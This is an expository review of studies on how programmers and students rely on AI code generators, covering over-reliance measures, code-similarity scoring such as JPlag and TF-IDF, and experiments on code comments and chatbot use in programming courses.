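# How Programmers' Reliance on AI Code Generators Shapes the Code They Write

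## Kinds of reliance on AI-written code and how they are measured

AI code generators write source code from a request in ordinary language or from the code already in a file. They run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The programmer can keep the output whole, rework it, borrow an idea from it, or throw it away. Adoption means using AI-written code in one's own work, whole or in part. Adaptation means changing that code, or changing one's own solution in response to it.

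Relying on AI-written code can affect people other than the developer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that developers who skip verification may ship applications with critical security holes. When many people rely on the same source, its errors can also appear in many places at once, a risk that Burtch (2026) discusses as monoculture in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*. Much of the debate about AI-generated software therefore concerns human oversight, that is, whether people can understand the code, detect its faults, and stop or correct it before it does harm.

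### Completion, chat and agents

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) orders the three forms of AI coding tools by how much of the work the tool does.

Line completion takes over the least of the programmer's work. As the programmer types, the editor suggests the next few words or lines, and one keystroke inserts them. The programmer decides whether to accept a suggestion many times an hour, usually with the surrounding code still in mind.

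In chat, the programmer describes a problem and gets back a block of code, often with an explanation. The programmer has more to decide here: how to phrase the question, which parts of the answer to copy, where to put them, and what to change so they fit.

A coding agent combines a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. The person sets the task and judges the whole set of changes at the end. On a shared codebase, those changes usually form a pull request, which somebody reviews before merging it. The person can have very little to do. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026), an operator pasted fixed prompts, typed "Continue" when an agent stopped, and never edited the code. All 15 trial rewrites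 of one open-source project eventually passed the behavioural tests, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes.

"Accepting AI code" can mean anything from pressing a key to merging a rewritten program. Acceptance rates suit completions, but for agents, researchers can measure the survival rate, which is the share of the agent's final code that the developer keeps in the commit (the saved version).

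### Three separate questions

"People copy the AI" can mean that a person's finished code closely matches the code the model gave them (similarity to the model), that different people's solutions to the same problem become more alike (convergence among programmers), or that people accept code that is wrong.

Any of these can happen without the others. If thirty students ask a chatbot for a sorting function, all get the same correct one and all paste it in, similarity and convergence are as high as they can be, but nobody has made a mistake. If the students word their requests differently and get thirty different functions, pasting them still gives perfect similarity to the model's output, but the class may be no more uniform than before. A programmer who renames every variable in a faulty function and reorders its code but keeps the fault will score low on similarity despite having accepted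 the error.

Burtch raises a related objection to studies that test models without human users. Repeated requests to one model, or to several, tend to return similar answers, which is a plausible mechanism for convergence. But this doesn't show that the similar answers end up in people's final code, because people prompt differently and edit what they get.

### Over-reliance and appropriate reliance

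Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong or unsuitable. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a feeling. Heavy use alone is not over-reliance. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, also emphasises whether users adjust their trust to what the tool can do, regardless of how often they use it.

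*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) classifies decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the human accepted its answer. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each see the same 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each accepts 80.

| | AI is right (80) | AI is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | Appropriate reliance: Ana 78, Ben 62 | Over-reliance: Ana 2, Ben 18 |
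| Human rejects | Under-reliance: Ana 2, Ben 18 | Appropriate reliance: Ana 18, Ben 2 |

Ana and Ben both accept 80% of the suggestions they see. But Vasconcelos and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, which is 10% for Ana and 90% for Ben. Ben accepts 18 wrong suggestions, slightly more than the 16 he would accept on average if he picked 80 suggestions at random.

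If all the AI code in a study is correct, the right-hand column of the table is empty, so the study can measure adoption and under-reliance but not over-reliance.

Real code doesn't always fit the table's four boxes. If one line of a forty-line suggestion is wrong, the sensible response is to repair that line and keep the rest, so repair also counts as appropriate reliance. Repair depends on a step that the table leaves out. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) emphasizes that people have to notice that an AI system made a choice before they can judge or correct it. A missing check for empty input is hard to notice because nothing on the screen marks its absence.

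Agreement also isn't the same as reliance, because Ana may have accepted a line she was already about to type. Researchers who study advice therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. They can then report the switch fraction (how often people drop their own answer for the AI's) or the weight of advice (how far people move towards the AI's answer). Someone who estimates 100, hears 60 and settles on 80 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that the simpler of these measures work for language models, because conversations have no single decision point and people can use part of an answer while rejecting the rest. They suggest measuring how much of the output people use and how similar the texts are, which for programmers means comparing code.

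### Automation bias and the price of checking

Concern about over-reliance on automation predates language models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected their automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

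Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions without checking them enough. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, divides the resulting errors into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. A reviewer who overlooks a bug because the automated checks found nothing makes an omission error, while a programmer who accepts a suggestion that contradicts the written requirements makes a commission error.

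Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flying task in which they followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. One group also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

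The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also did better overall than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An aid can therefore raise the total score and still cause errors that people would hardly ever make on their own.

One explanation for over-reliance is that checking the AI's answer takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five online experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI gave only its answer, people over-relied more on 25-by-25 mazes than on 10-by-10 ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed route made no clear difference at those sizes, but it reduced over-reliance on 50-by-50 mazes, where tracing a path by eye is hard.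 Describing the same route in words led to more over-reliance than highlighting it. Paying people more for correct answers reduced over-reliance. On this account, over-reliance is a choice that depends on the effort and rewards of checking, rather than a fixed cognitive defect.

The account carries over fairly naturally to programming, though mazes are very different from software. Reading someone else's code is slow, and running it is often quicker. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), all six failures to judge AI code correctly came from programmers who had no live display of the values the code produced. The failures were over-reliance on one task and under-reliance on another. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) add that workplace deadlines create an incentive to check less, because careful reading,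 testing and repair can use up the time that the tool saved.

The evidence is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a test of software that alerts clinicians to prescribing errors, found both omission and commission errors, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected how many there were. Perhaps a single alert doesn't take more effort to verify in a more complex case, or perhaps effort explains less of automation bias than the maze experiments suggest.

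### Comparing two pieces of code

The simplest method is to match lines, dividing the number of lines two programs share by the number of distinct lines across both. Two ten-line programs with five lines in common have fifteen distinct lines between them, so their score is one third. Renaming a variable that appears throughout one of the programs makes the score drop sharply, even though the program behaves the same.

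Plagiarism detectors can recognize copied code despite renaming by comparing tokens, which label what each piece of code does. JPlag, a widely used detector first described by Prechelt, Malpohl and Phlippsen (2000), turns the Java line `int count = 0;` into two tokens, one for defining a variable and one for assigning a value. The line `int total = 5;` produces the same two tokens, while comments and spacing produce none. JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that two files share, marks it as used, and repeats until no shared run reaches a minimum length. Similarity is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the combined length of both files. If a 300-token program contains a full copy of a 100-token program, their similarity is 200/400, or 50%. Dividing the matched tokens by the length of the shorter file would instead give 100%. Prechelt and colleagues considered both measures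 and chose the first, in which 100% means that the two token sequences are equivalent. MOSS, another detector, compares sets of numerical fingerprints taken from short token runs.

A low similarity score doesn't prove that code was written independently. In 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, cited a maximum JPlag similarity of 1.29% after an agent-assisted rewrite whose independence from the old code was in dispute. Moumoula and colleagues then had agents rewrite six projects from scratch with the original code in the workspace. Of 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25%, so a low score can't rule out that the writer had access to the source. Scores also varied between runs. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical runs produced scores on both sides of 25%. No agreed threshold separates copied code from independent code. High scores can mislead too, because a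 small task may have only a few sensible solutions. An experiment therefore needs a group working without AI to show how similar people's code would have been anyway.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) treats a program as an unordered collection of words or short phrases. It counts each term and gives more weight to terms that few other programs contain. A common version multiplies the count by the logarithm of (number of programs ÷ number of programs containing the term). Among 100 programs, a term found in all of them gets a weight of log(1), which is zero, while a variable name found in only four gets log(25), about 3.2.

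An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it comes from a neural network trained to give similar numbers to code with a similar purpose and method. Burtch tested how embeddings and TF-IDF differ on artificial programs that combined five modelling approaches with five naming styles. Embeddings put programs closer together when they shared an approach, even if their variable names differed, while TF-IDF put them closer when they shared a naming style, even if their approaches differed. This result is reassuring, but programs built for a test are tidier than the code people write.

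Researchers often compare two such lists using cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose program A uses the word `sum` three times and `sort` four times, so its list is (3, 4), while program B's list is (6, 8) and program C's is (5, 0). The cosine for A and C is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3×5 + 4×0 = 15, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors, 5×5 = 25. This gives 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. For A and B, the cosine is 50/(5×10) = 1 and the distance is zero, because B uses each word twice as often as A and so in the same proportions.

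The distance between a programmer's code and the AI code they saw measures the programmer's similarity to the model. The average distance between two programmers' code, taken over every pair in a group, measures convergence. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and if their average distance falls, their code is becoming more alike.

These measures do not show whether the code works. The original JPlag settings for Java ignore the comparison in a loop condition, so `while (i < n)` and `while (i <= n)` produce identical tokens, even though the second may run one step too far and crash.

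### Asking people

A simpler way to measure reliance is to ask programmers how much they rely on AI, as many surveys do. Most respondents in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* rejected deploying generated code without review. Their answers are good evidence of what they consider acceptable, but weaker evidence of what they actually do.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to finish a task. They used screen and keystroke recordings to estimate how many work steps the AI had saved, and the estimate was clearly higher in the one-hour group. The developers' own ratings of mental load were almost the same in both groups. O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate AI output was not reliably associated with the checks they reported making,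 but was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

Better questionnaires would be of limited help because over-reliance is usually unintentional. Programmers can't report accepting a faulty function if they don't know it is faulty, and accepting one knowingly is a different kind of decision. To count the unknowing cases, researchers have to know where the faults are, which they can do most reliably by planting the faults themselves.

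## The JavaScript experiment on adopting a correct AI solution

Adoption is easier to measure than over-reliance because researchers don't have to plant faults in the code. They can give programmers a working solution and compare it with what the programmers submit. Li, Treude and Turel (2026), in *Do comments and expertise still matter?*, did this with 173 people writing short JavaScript programs.

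Li and colleagues' experiment was mainly about comments, the notes in ordinary language that programmers write in code for human readers and the computer ignores. They expected people to adopt more of an AI solution if it had comments, and expected comments to matter less to experienced programmers, who can read code without help. Comments raised adoption modestly. They found no sign that experience weakened the effect, though the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

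### How the experiment worked

Li and colleagues recruited 251 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After answering questions about their programming background, each participant got one of five problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise. Two problems were easy, two were medium and one was hard. One of the easy problems was to check whether the letters in one text are enough to spell another. The hard one was to find the length of the longest stretch of correctly paired brackets in a string. For `)()())`, the answer is 4.

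Participants had to try the problem alone before they saw any AI code. Li and colleagues added this step because people in a pilot run often copied the AI's answer without understanding the question. The next page showed a solution from ChatGPT-4, which participants could use to improve what they had written. The solution included comments for some participants but not for others. Every solution passed all of LeetCode's tests. On both pages, participants could also run their own code against ten tests whose contents they couldn't see.

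Li and colleagues paid participants £2.60 and promised £1 more for high-quality code. They gave everyone the bonus because they decided that quality was too hard to judge objectively. The survey ran in full-screen mode to discourage people from looking for help elsewhere. They discarded the responses of anyone who left that mode more than twice or for longer than two seconds. They also discarded final code that made no real attempt at the problem, such as a program that always answered "true". Of the 173 people who remained, 46% were IT professionals and about 31% were students in IT-related fields. Half had been programming for three years or less.

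Participants first attempted the task alone, whereas in ordinary use people can ask the AI straight away. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which making people engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but required more effort. The participants may therefore have copied less blindly than people who ask the AI as soon as they have read the question.

### Four ways to score similarity

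Li and colleagues measured adoption by comparing each participant's second submission with the AI solution that the participant had seen. They counted matching lines and used JPlag to count matching tokens. They got four measures by dividing each count separately by the length of the participant's code, which gives the share of the submission that matches the AI's code, and by the length of the AI's code, which gives the share of the AI's solution that appears in the submission.

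Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the AI offers this seven-line solution:

```javascript
function largest(nums) {
  let best = nums[0];
  for (const n of nums) {
    if (n > best) best = n;
  }
  return best;
}
```

The participant keeps the method, renames `best` to `max` and adds a check for an empty list, which makes ten lines:

```javascript
function largest(nums) {
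  if (nums.length === 0) {
    return null;
  }
  let max = nums[0];
  for (const n of nums) {
    if (n > max) max = n;
  }
  return max;
}
```

If each line can match only once, the programs share four lines: the opening line, the line that starts the loop, and two closing braces that the participant would have typed anyway. That is 40% of the participant's ten lines and 57% of the AI's seven. Without the renaming, all seven of the AI's lines would match, and the scores would be 70% and 100%.

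JPlag handles the renaming, but it only counts matching runs of at least a minimum length, which is a weakness here. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) calls this JPlag's main disadvantage because it rules out work with short submissions. The LeetCode solutions are longer than the example above but still short, so the token scores may be rather coarse.

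None of the four measures counts comments, because both JPlag and the line comparison ignore them. Li and colleagues noticed that most participants who saw comments copied them, and copying them alone would have raised the commented group's scores if comments had counted. The group's higher similarity must therefore come from the code itself.

The measures also miss some kinds of influence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would not detect whether a participant had picked up the AI's naming style. Someone who read the AI's solution, understood the idea and wrote it in a different form could also score low, although this fits the meaning of adaptation fairly well.

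Li and colleagues combined the four measures into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how several measures vary together. The score accounted for about 83% of the variation in the four measures, so they mostly rose and fell together and little information was lost. But the score has no natural unit, so a rise of 0.3 can't be converted into a number of extra copied lines.

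### The effect of comments

People who saw comments submitted code that was more similar to the AI's (coefficient 0.336, p = 0.027). If comments made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 2.7% of the time. Statistical software usually scales a merged score to have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The published figures fit that scaling, so the effect is about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw comments would have more AI-like code than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if comments had no effect.

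The estimate is also imprecise. The coefficient and its p value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.63, which ranges from almost no effect to a fairly large one.

Comments explain little of why some people's code resembled the AI's more than others' did. Li and colleagues fitted a regression model with three predictors: comments, expertise, and the interaction between them. They report an F value of 2.724, which compares the variation that the predictors explain with the variation left over. With 173 people and three predictors, 169 degrees of freedom remain (173 − 3 − 1), and the share of variance explained follows from these numbers:

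R² = (3 × 2.724) ÷ (3 × 2.724 + 169) = 8.172 ÷ 177.172 ≈ 0.046

That is about 5%, or about 3% after the usual correction for the variance three predictors would explain by chance. Some of the remaining variance could come from which of the five problems each person got, since the problems differ in difficulty and number of sensible solutions, but the model doesn't include the problem as a predictor.

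An early version of the paper calls this model significant but gives its overall p value as 0.46. That figure is probably missing a zero, because an F of 2.724 with these degrees of freedom corresponds to a p value of about 0.046.

### Expertise and attitudes

Li and colleagues measured expertise with six questions about programming in general, JavaScript, and the topic of the problem, such as linked lists or trees. More expert participants had slightly lower similarity scores, but the difference was not statistically significant (coefficient −0.113, p = 0.253). The effect of comments did not detectably change with expertise (interaction coefficient −0.015, p = 0.922). Li and colleagues conclude that comments increase adoption regardless of expertise.

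That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from about −0.32 to 0.29, again assuming standard scaling. For someone one standard deviation above the average in expertise, comments might matter nearly twice as much as they do for the average participant, or hardly at all. The sample also had few veterans, since three quarters of the participants had five years of experience or less. The expertise score was based on self-reports, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Baltes and Diehl, who found that neither self-ratings nor years of experience reliably measure a programmer's expertise.

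Participants' acceptance and fear of AI were also unrelated to how much code they adopted. They rated how much they trusted AI code generators and found them useful, and how much they feared the tools, job losses and the destruction of humankind. When Li and colleagues added these attitudes to the model along with age and gender, the coefficient for comments changed only slightly, from 0.336 to 0.354.

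Li and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on what people say about their willingness to use AI. They may be right, but the experiment also gave attitudes little chance to affect adoption. In everyday work, people who distrust a code generator can choose not to open it. In the experiment, everyone received an AI solution and was asked on the same page to improve their code with its help. Sceptics could run the AI's code against the tests and see that it worked.

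### The missing baseline

Only seven of the 173 participants submitted the same code on both pages. Li and colleagues infer that the AI solution influenced the other 96%. But participants could change their code without copying the AI's. They had a second chance at a problem they might not have solved, tests to run and the promise of a bonus. Some would surely have fixed a mistake or finished a half-written loop without any AI code on the page. The AI may also have influenced participants who changed nothing, since they may have read its solution and decided that their own was fine. Measuring how many people changed their code because of the AI would have required a group that got a second attempt without it.

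The similarity scores have the same problem, because independent solutions to small tasks tend to look alike. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) cites an analysis of exercises with solutions of about ten lines, in which MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions to some problems as similar despite no evidence of cheating. LeetCode problems are particularly prone to this because they are popular practice material, and some participants may have learned the standard solution years before.

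The participants' first attempts would provide a partial baseline. If someone's first attempt shared 30% of its lines with the AI's solution and the second shared 70%, the 40-point rise would measure adoption better than the 70% alone, though it would still include any improvements the person would have made without help. The early version of the paper reports similarity only for the second submission. But the calculation should be possible, because Li and colleagues have published their raw data and must have compared the two submissions to find the seven people who changed nothing.

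The lack of a baseline weakens the finding about comments much less. If people were randomly assigned to the two versions, chance resemblance to the AI's code should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out in a comparison between them.

A more serious worry is that the code may have differed between the versions. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to add meaningful comments in one request and no comments in the other. A language model can give different code each time, and the description of the procedure doesn't establish that the two programs were identical apart from their comments. If the commented solution to one problem used the approach most people would choose anyway, participants who saw it would score higher on similarity without having copied any more. The first attempts, written before anyone saw the AI's code, could settle this too. If the two versions were equally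 close to what people write on their own, the first attempts of the group about to see comments should be no more similar to the commented version than the other group's are to the uncommented one.

The exclusions add a smaller doubt. Li and colleagues used the final submissions both to judge effort and to measure adoption. Someone who ignored the AI and submitted a program that always answered "true" would have had a very low similarity score, but they excluded such people from the analysis. This could distort the comparison if comments affected how many people gave up.

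### Are comments a help or a lure?

Li and colleagues advise companies that build AI coding tools to make sure that the code comes with comments, partly because this would encourage more programmers to use it. Whether that is good advice depends on how comments affect programmers' judgement when the code is wrong, and this experiment doesn't show this because all its AI code was correct. It measured adoption rather than over-reliance, since copying every line was a sensible way to earn the bonus.

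Comments could raise adoption by helping people understand the code, which should also help them spot code that doesn't do what they need. Or comments could make code look careful and professional, which would raise acceptance of good and bad code alike. Li and colleagues suggest that comprehension explains the effect among novices and that experts may read comments as a sign of quality. They measured neither understanding nor perceived quality, so both explanations are guesses. Earlier research they cite lends some support to each. Kolodziej found that people understood commented code faster and answered more questions about it correctly, while Börstler and Paech found that even poor comments made people feel they understood code better.

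No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment, but a related one found a similar preference for comments. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) showed 91 people a simulated version of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Participants rated the helpfulness of Python answers on a seven-point scale. The answers to each question did much the same thing when run, and the experimenters varied which ones had comments. People with at least two years of programming experience rated uncommented code 4.39 on average and code with blocks of comments 5.48. Less experienced people gave average ratings of 4.07 and 5.60. An answer's position on the page and the votes it had supposedly received made no significant difference.

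As in the JavaScript experiment, Figl and colleagues used working code, and comments appealed to both groups. But their participants gave ratings, and people don't necessarily use the code they rate highest.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did include wrong AI output. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. In their experiment, 86 Python programmers each read ten functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's output was right. Most of the assertions came with a comment describing them, and the researchers deliberately made some of these comments inaccurate.

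Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The worst result came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion gave the expected result as [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw that assertion recognized it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognized it as right.

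Comments didn't help, even when they were accurate. People took longer on the task with an exact comment (about 115 seconds, against 94 without one) and were no more accurate. This counts against the idea that comments work by improving understanding, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that they act as a lure either. If comments simply made people more accepting, accuracy should have gone up for correct assertions and down for incorrect ones, and Kaufman and Murali found no such split.

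Only incomplete comments, which left out a condition that the assertion contained, seemed to do harm. Accuracy was 54% with these comments and 63% with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance. But accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Confidence, meanwhile, rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. As in the JavaScript experiment, experience made no detectable difference.

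Judging an assertion, which is a single statement, is different from deciding whether to use a whole function. Still, incomplete comments are a realistic danger. When a language model writes code and comments together, any requirement it overlooks will probably be missing from both. The comment then matches the code, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that text helps more when it gives people something to check the AI's answer against. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with AI decision aids in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. A reader can open a source and compare it with the answer, if the link works and the source is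 reliable.

A written specification can serve a similar purpose for code. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that developers were less likely to overtrust generated code when they had spelled out its constraints and edge cases. However, the developers with the most complete specifications trusted the code less than its performance justified, by about 22 points in one phase of the study and 18 in the other. That could lead them to rewrite or reject code that was fine.

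Li and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with faulty solutions. Separating the two explanations would require both correct and faulty code, each with and without comments. If comments help people understand the code, they should raise adoption of correct solutions and lower adoption of faulty ones. If people take comments as a sign of quality, adoption should rise for both.

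## Students who copy from a chatbot and how they handle planted errors

The AI code in the JavaScript experiment always worked, but in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave beginners a chatbot and an exercise that the chatbot usually got wrong.

The experiment took place at the University of Hamburg in late 2023 with volunteers from a first-semester Java course, and the analysis covered the work of 37 students. Each student had a chat window that looked like ChatGPT and ran GPT-3.5, the model students could use for free at the time. They didn't have to use the chatbot, but they couldn't look anything up elsewhere. They could submit code as often as they liked without penalty, and the system tested each attempt immediately.

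The chatbot could reliably solve most of the course's existing exercises, so Rahe and Maalej wrote a new one about `null`, which in Java stands for a missing object. A program that tries to use `null` as if it were an object fails with an error. In the first problem, students had to read the code for a simulated dog and write a method that made it fail with this error. Passing `null` wherever possible didn't work, so they had to trace what the dog object contained at each step and know that Java sometimes skips the second half of a condition. In the second problem, they had to add the missing check for `null`.

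The chatbot offered 80 solutions to the first problem, and only 8.8% of them were correct. It did better on the second, with 10 correct solutions out of 13.

Fourteen students never used the chatbot. Of the 23 who did, 17 asked it at least once to solve the problem outright. Requests for code made up 62% of relevant prompts, and the rest were for hints, facts or explanations.

### Replacing an answer instead of repairing it

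Rahe and Maalej measured similarity with the Ratcliff/Obershelp method, which finds the longest stretch of characters that two texts share and then looks for more on either side of it. The score uses JPlag's formula, with characters in place of tokens. For example, the invented lines `dog.fetch(null);` and `dog.fetch(stick);` have 16 and 17 characters. They share `dog.fetch(` and `);`, which total 12 characters, so their similarity is (2 × 12) ÷ (16 + 17), or about 73%.

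After the chatbot had generated code for a student, the student's submissions had an average similarity to that code of 0.65 on the first problem and 0.66 on the second. As in the JavaScript experiment, these averages are hard to interpret because the exercise has few possible solutions. Rahe and Maalej counted a submission as a close match only if its similarity was above 90%, and 15 of the 23 chatbot users submitted at least one such match.

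Comparing each submission with the student's previous one is more informative. Consecutive submissions were 82.2% similar on average when students hadn't used the chatbot in between, and 64.1% similar when they had. When the chatbot had generated code in between, the new submission was closer to that code than to the student's previous attempt in 62% of cases.

Because character counts can't distinguish a new variable name from a new method, Rahe and Maalej also read through the changes that followed generated code:

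| What the student did | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Submitted the generated code with no change in meaning | 54.3% |
| Took over an idea from the generated solution | 13.6% |
| Took over a piece of syntax | 11.1% |
| Followed a written explanation | 2.5% |
| Made a change unrelated to the chatbot's answer | 18.5% |

These percentages are consistent with 44 complete copies out of 81 changes. Some students contributed several changes, so 54.3% isn't the share of students who copied.

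Suppose a student's method takes the right approach but has one wrong condition. The student could improve it by finding and correcting that condition. Replacing the whole method with the chatbot's removes the wrong condition but also discards the student's correct approach, and the student then has to understand code they didn't write. On the first problem, the chatbot's code was also usually wrong.

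Some of the gap between 82.2% and 64.1% could have appeared without a chatbot, because people tend to ask for help when they are stuck, which is also when they are most likely to abandon an attempt and start again. This explains the complete copies less well, since a student starting again would rarely write exactly the code that the chatbot had just produced.

Rahe and Maalej conclude that most students who used the chatbot hadn't set out to cheat and turned to it for code after failing on their own. This is supported by the fact that no student's first submission was a generated solution, although about a quarter of the chatbot users had asked for code before their first submission.

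Submitting wrong code here is less clearly a sign of over-reliance, because submitting carried no penalty and produced a test result within moments. Students could paste in a doubtful solution just to check it. Stronger evidence of over-reliance is that students kept returning to the chatbot after its code had failed. Many pasted in generated code, got an error, sent the error to the chatbot and pasted in its next answer. Two students each asked for a fix 13 times. Another gave up after the chatbot incorrectly responded that the problem had no solution.

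In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) had reported something similar among 19 beginners trying GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, for the first time. Some "drifted" from one wrong suggestion to the next and got lost.

Students could also have trouble using a correct answer. One Hamburg student received a working solution that included the word `static`, which the course hadn't covered and the test system rejected. The chatbot removed it, but the student copied only the body of the corrected method and left `static` in the first line. The student submitted a successful solution nine minutes after the first correct answer.

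### Beginners using Codex

Rahe and Maalej note that their 0.65 agrees with the 63% that Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*. In that earlier study, 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned Python, and 33 of them could use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The children worked through up to 45 small tasks, and after each one they had to modify the finished program without AI.

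The two averages agree partly by coincidence. Kazemitabaar and colleagues used a different measure, the Jaccard coefficient, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either. Their scores also had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. With a mean of 63%, the largest possible standard deviation is about 48 points, reached only if every score is 0% or 100%. Most of the children's programs must therefore have consisted almost entirely of Codex's code or contained little of it. In 49% of the tasks where they used Codex, the children submitted its code unmodified. The Hamburg scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

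In a second analysis of the same data, Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023), in *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, sorted the Codex group's work into four approaches:

| Approach | Share of tasks | Average score, writing the program | Average score, modifying it without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt: Codex writes the whole solution | 46% | 96% | 62% |
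| Step by step: Codex writes it in parts | 6% | 76% | 55% |
| Hybrid: the learner writes some parts, Codex others | 19% | 77% | 73% |
| Manual: the learner writes everything | 29% | 63% | 73% |

Learners chose their own approach for each task, so it is hard to tell whether using a single prompt itself leads to the best program and the least understanding. They submitted unmodified Codex code most often on loops and arrays, which came late in the course, and programs with loops are harder to modify than a program that prints a greeting, whoever wrote them.

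The link to later test scores is weak. Learners who often used a single prompt tended to do worse on tests one day and one week after the training, while those who often used the hybrid approach tended to do better. None of these relationships was statistically significant, though with 33 learners only a strong one would have been.

Access to Codex didn't lower test scores overall. A week after the training, the Codex group averaged 59% on writing programs without AI, compared with 50% for the group that had never had Codex, but the difference wasn't significant. The Codex group ran into more errors along the way, 1.58 per writing task against 0.99 (p = 0.042).

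Kazemitabaar and colleagues treat frequent use of the single-prompt approach as a sign of over-reliance. However, 81% of Codex's answers had no identifiable problem, so learners were often copying correct code. A better measure is how often learners kept code from Codex that they should have deleted, which they did in 27 of 72 cases (38%).

### What has changed since then

GPT-3.5 and Codex are several generations old, and students now use different kinds of tools. *Vibe coding before the trend* (2026) contrasts early 2025, when students struggled to install software and put files in the right place, with early 2026, when agents were standard and some students finished software development semesters without writing any code by hand. Nine of the 23 courses in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) named their tools, most often Claude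 Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

An agent changes files directly, so a student may never decide to copy something. The nearest equivalent to copying is approving the agent's changes without reading them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent with a chatbot in an experiment and found that people understood their own code less well if they pasted in the task as their prompt or accepted changes automatically.

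Copying from chatbots was still common in the spring of 2025. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026) gave a beginners' class at Purdue University 50 minutes to complete a number-guessing game, using any AI model the students liked. Of the 146 submissions the researchers could analyse, 119 reused AI code verbatim and only ten were largely independent of it. Students who copied the answer to a single prompt had a median score of 113 out of 130, compared with 103 for those who made little use of the AI, though the two groups' course grades did not differ significantly.

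The setting probably encouraged copying, because time was short and students had to hand in a chat transcript even though using AI was optional. Shao and colleagues excluded incomplete submissions, which may have removed some students who did not use a chatbot.

They also report that the students' programs converged. The evidence for this is weaker, because everyone started from the same partly written program and there was no class without AI for comparison. Similar code can carry similar mistakes. One instructor asked about AI use for *Editrail* (2026) had seen several students submit homework with the same bug as ChatGPT's solution.

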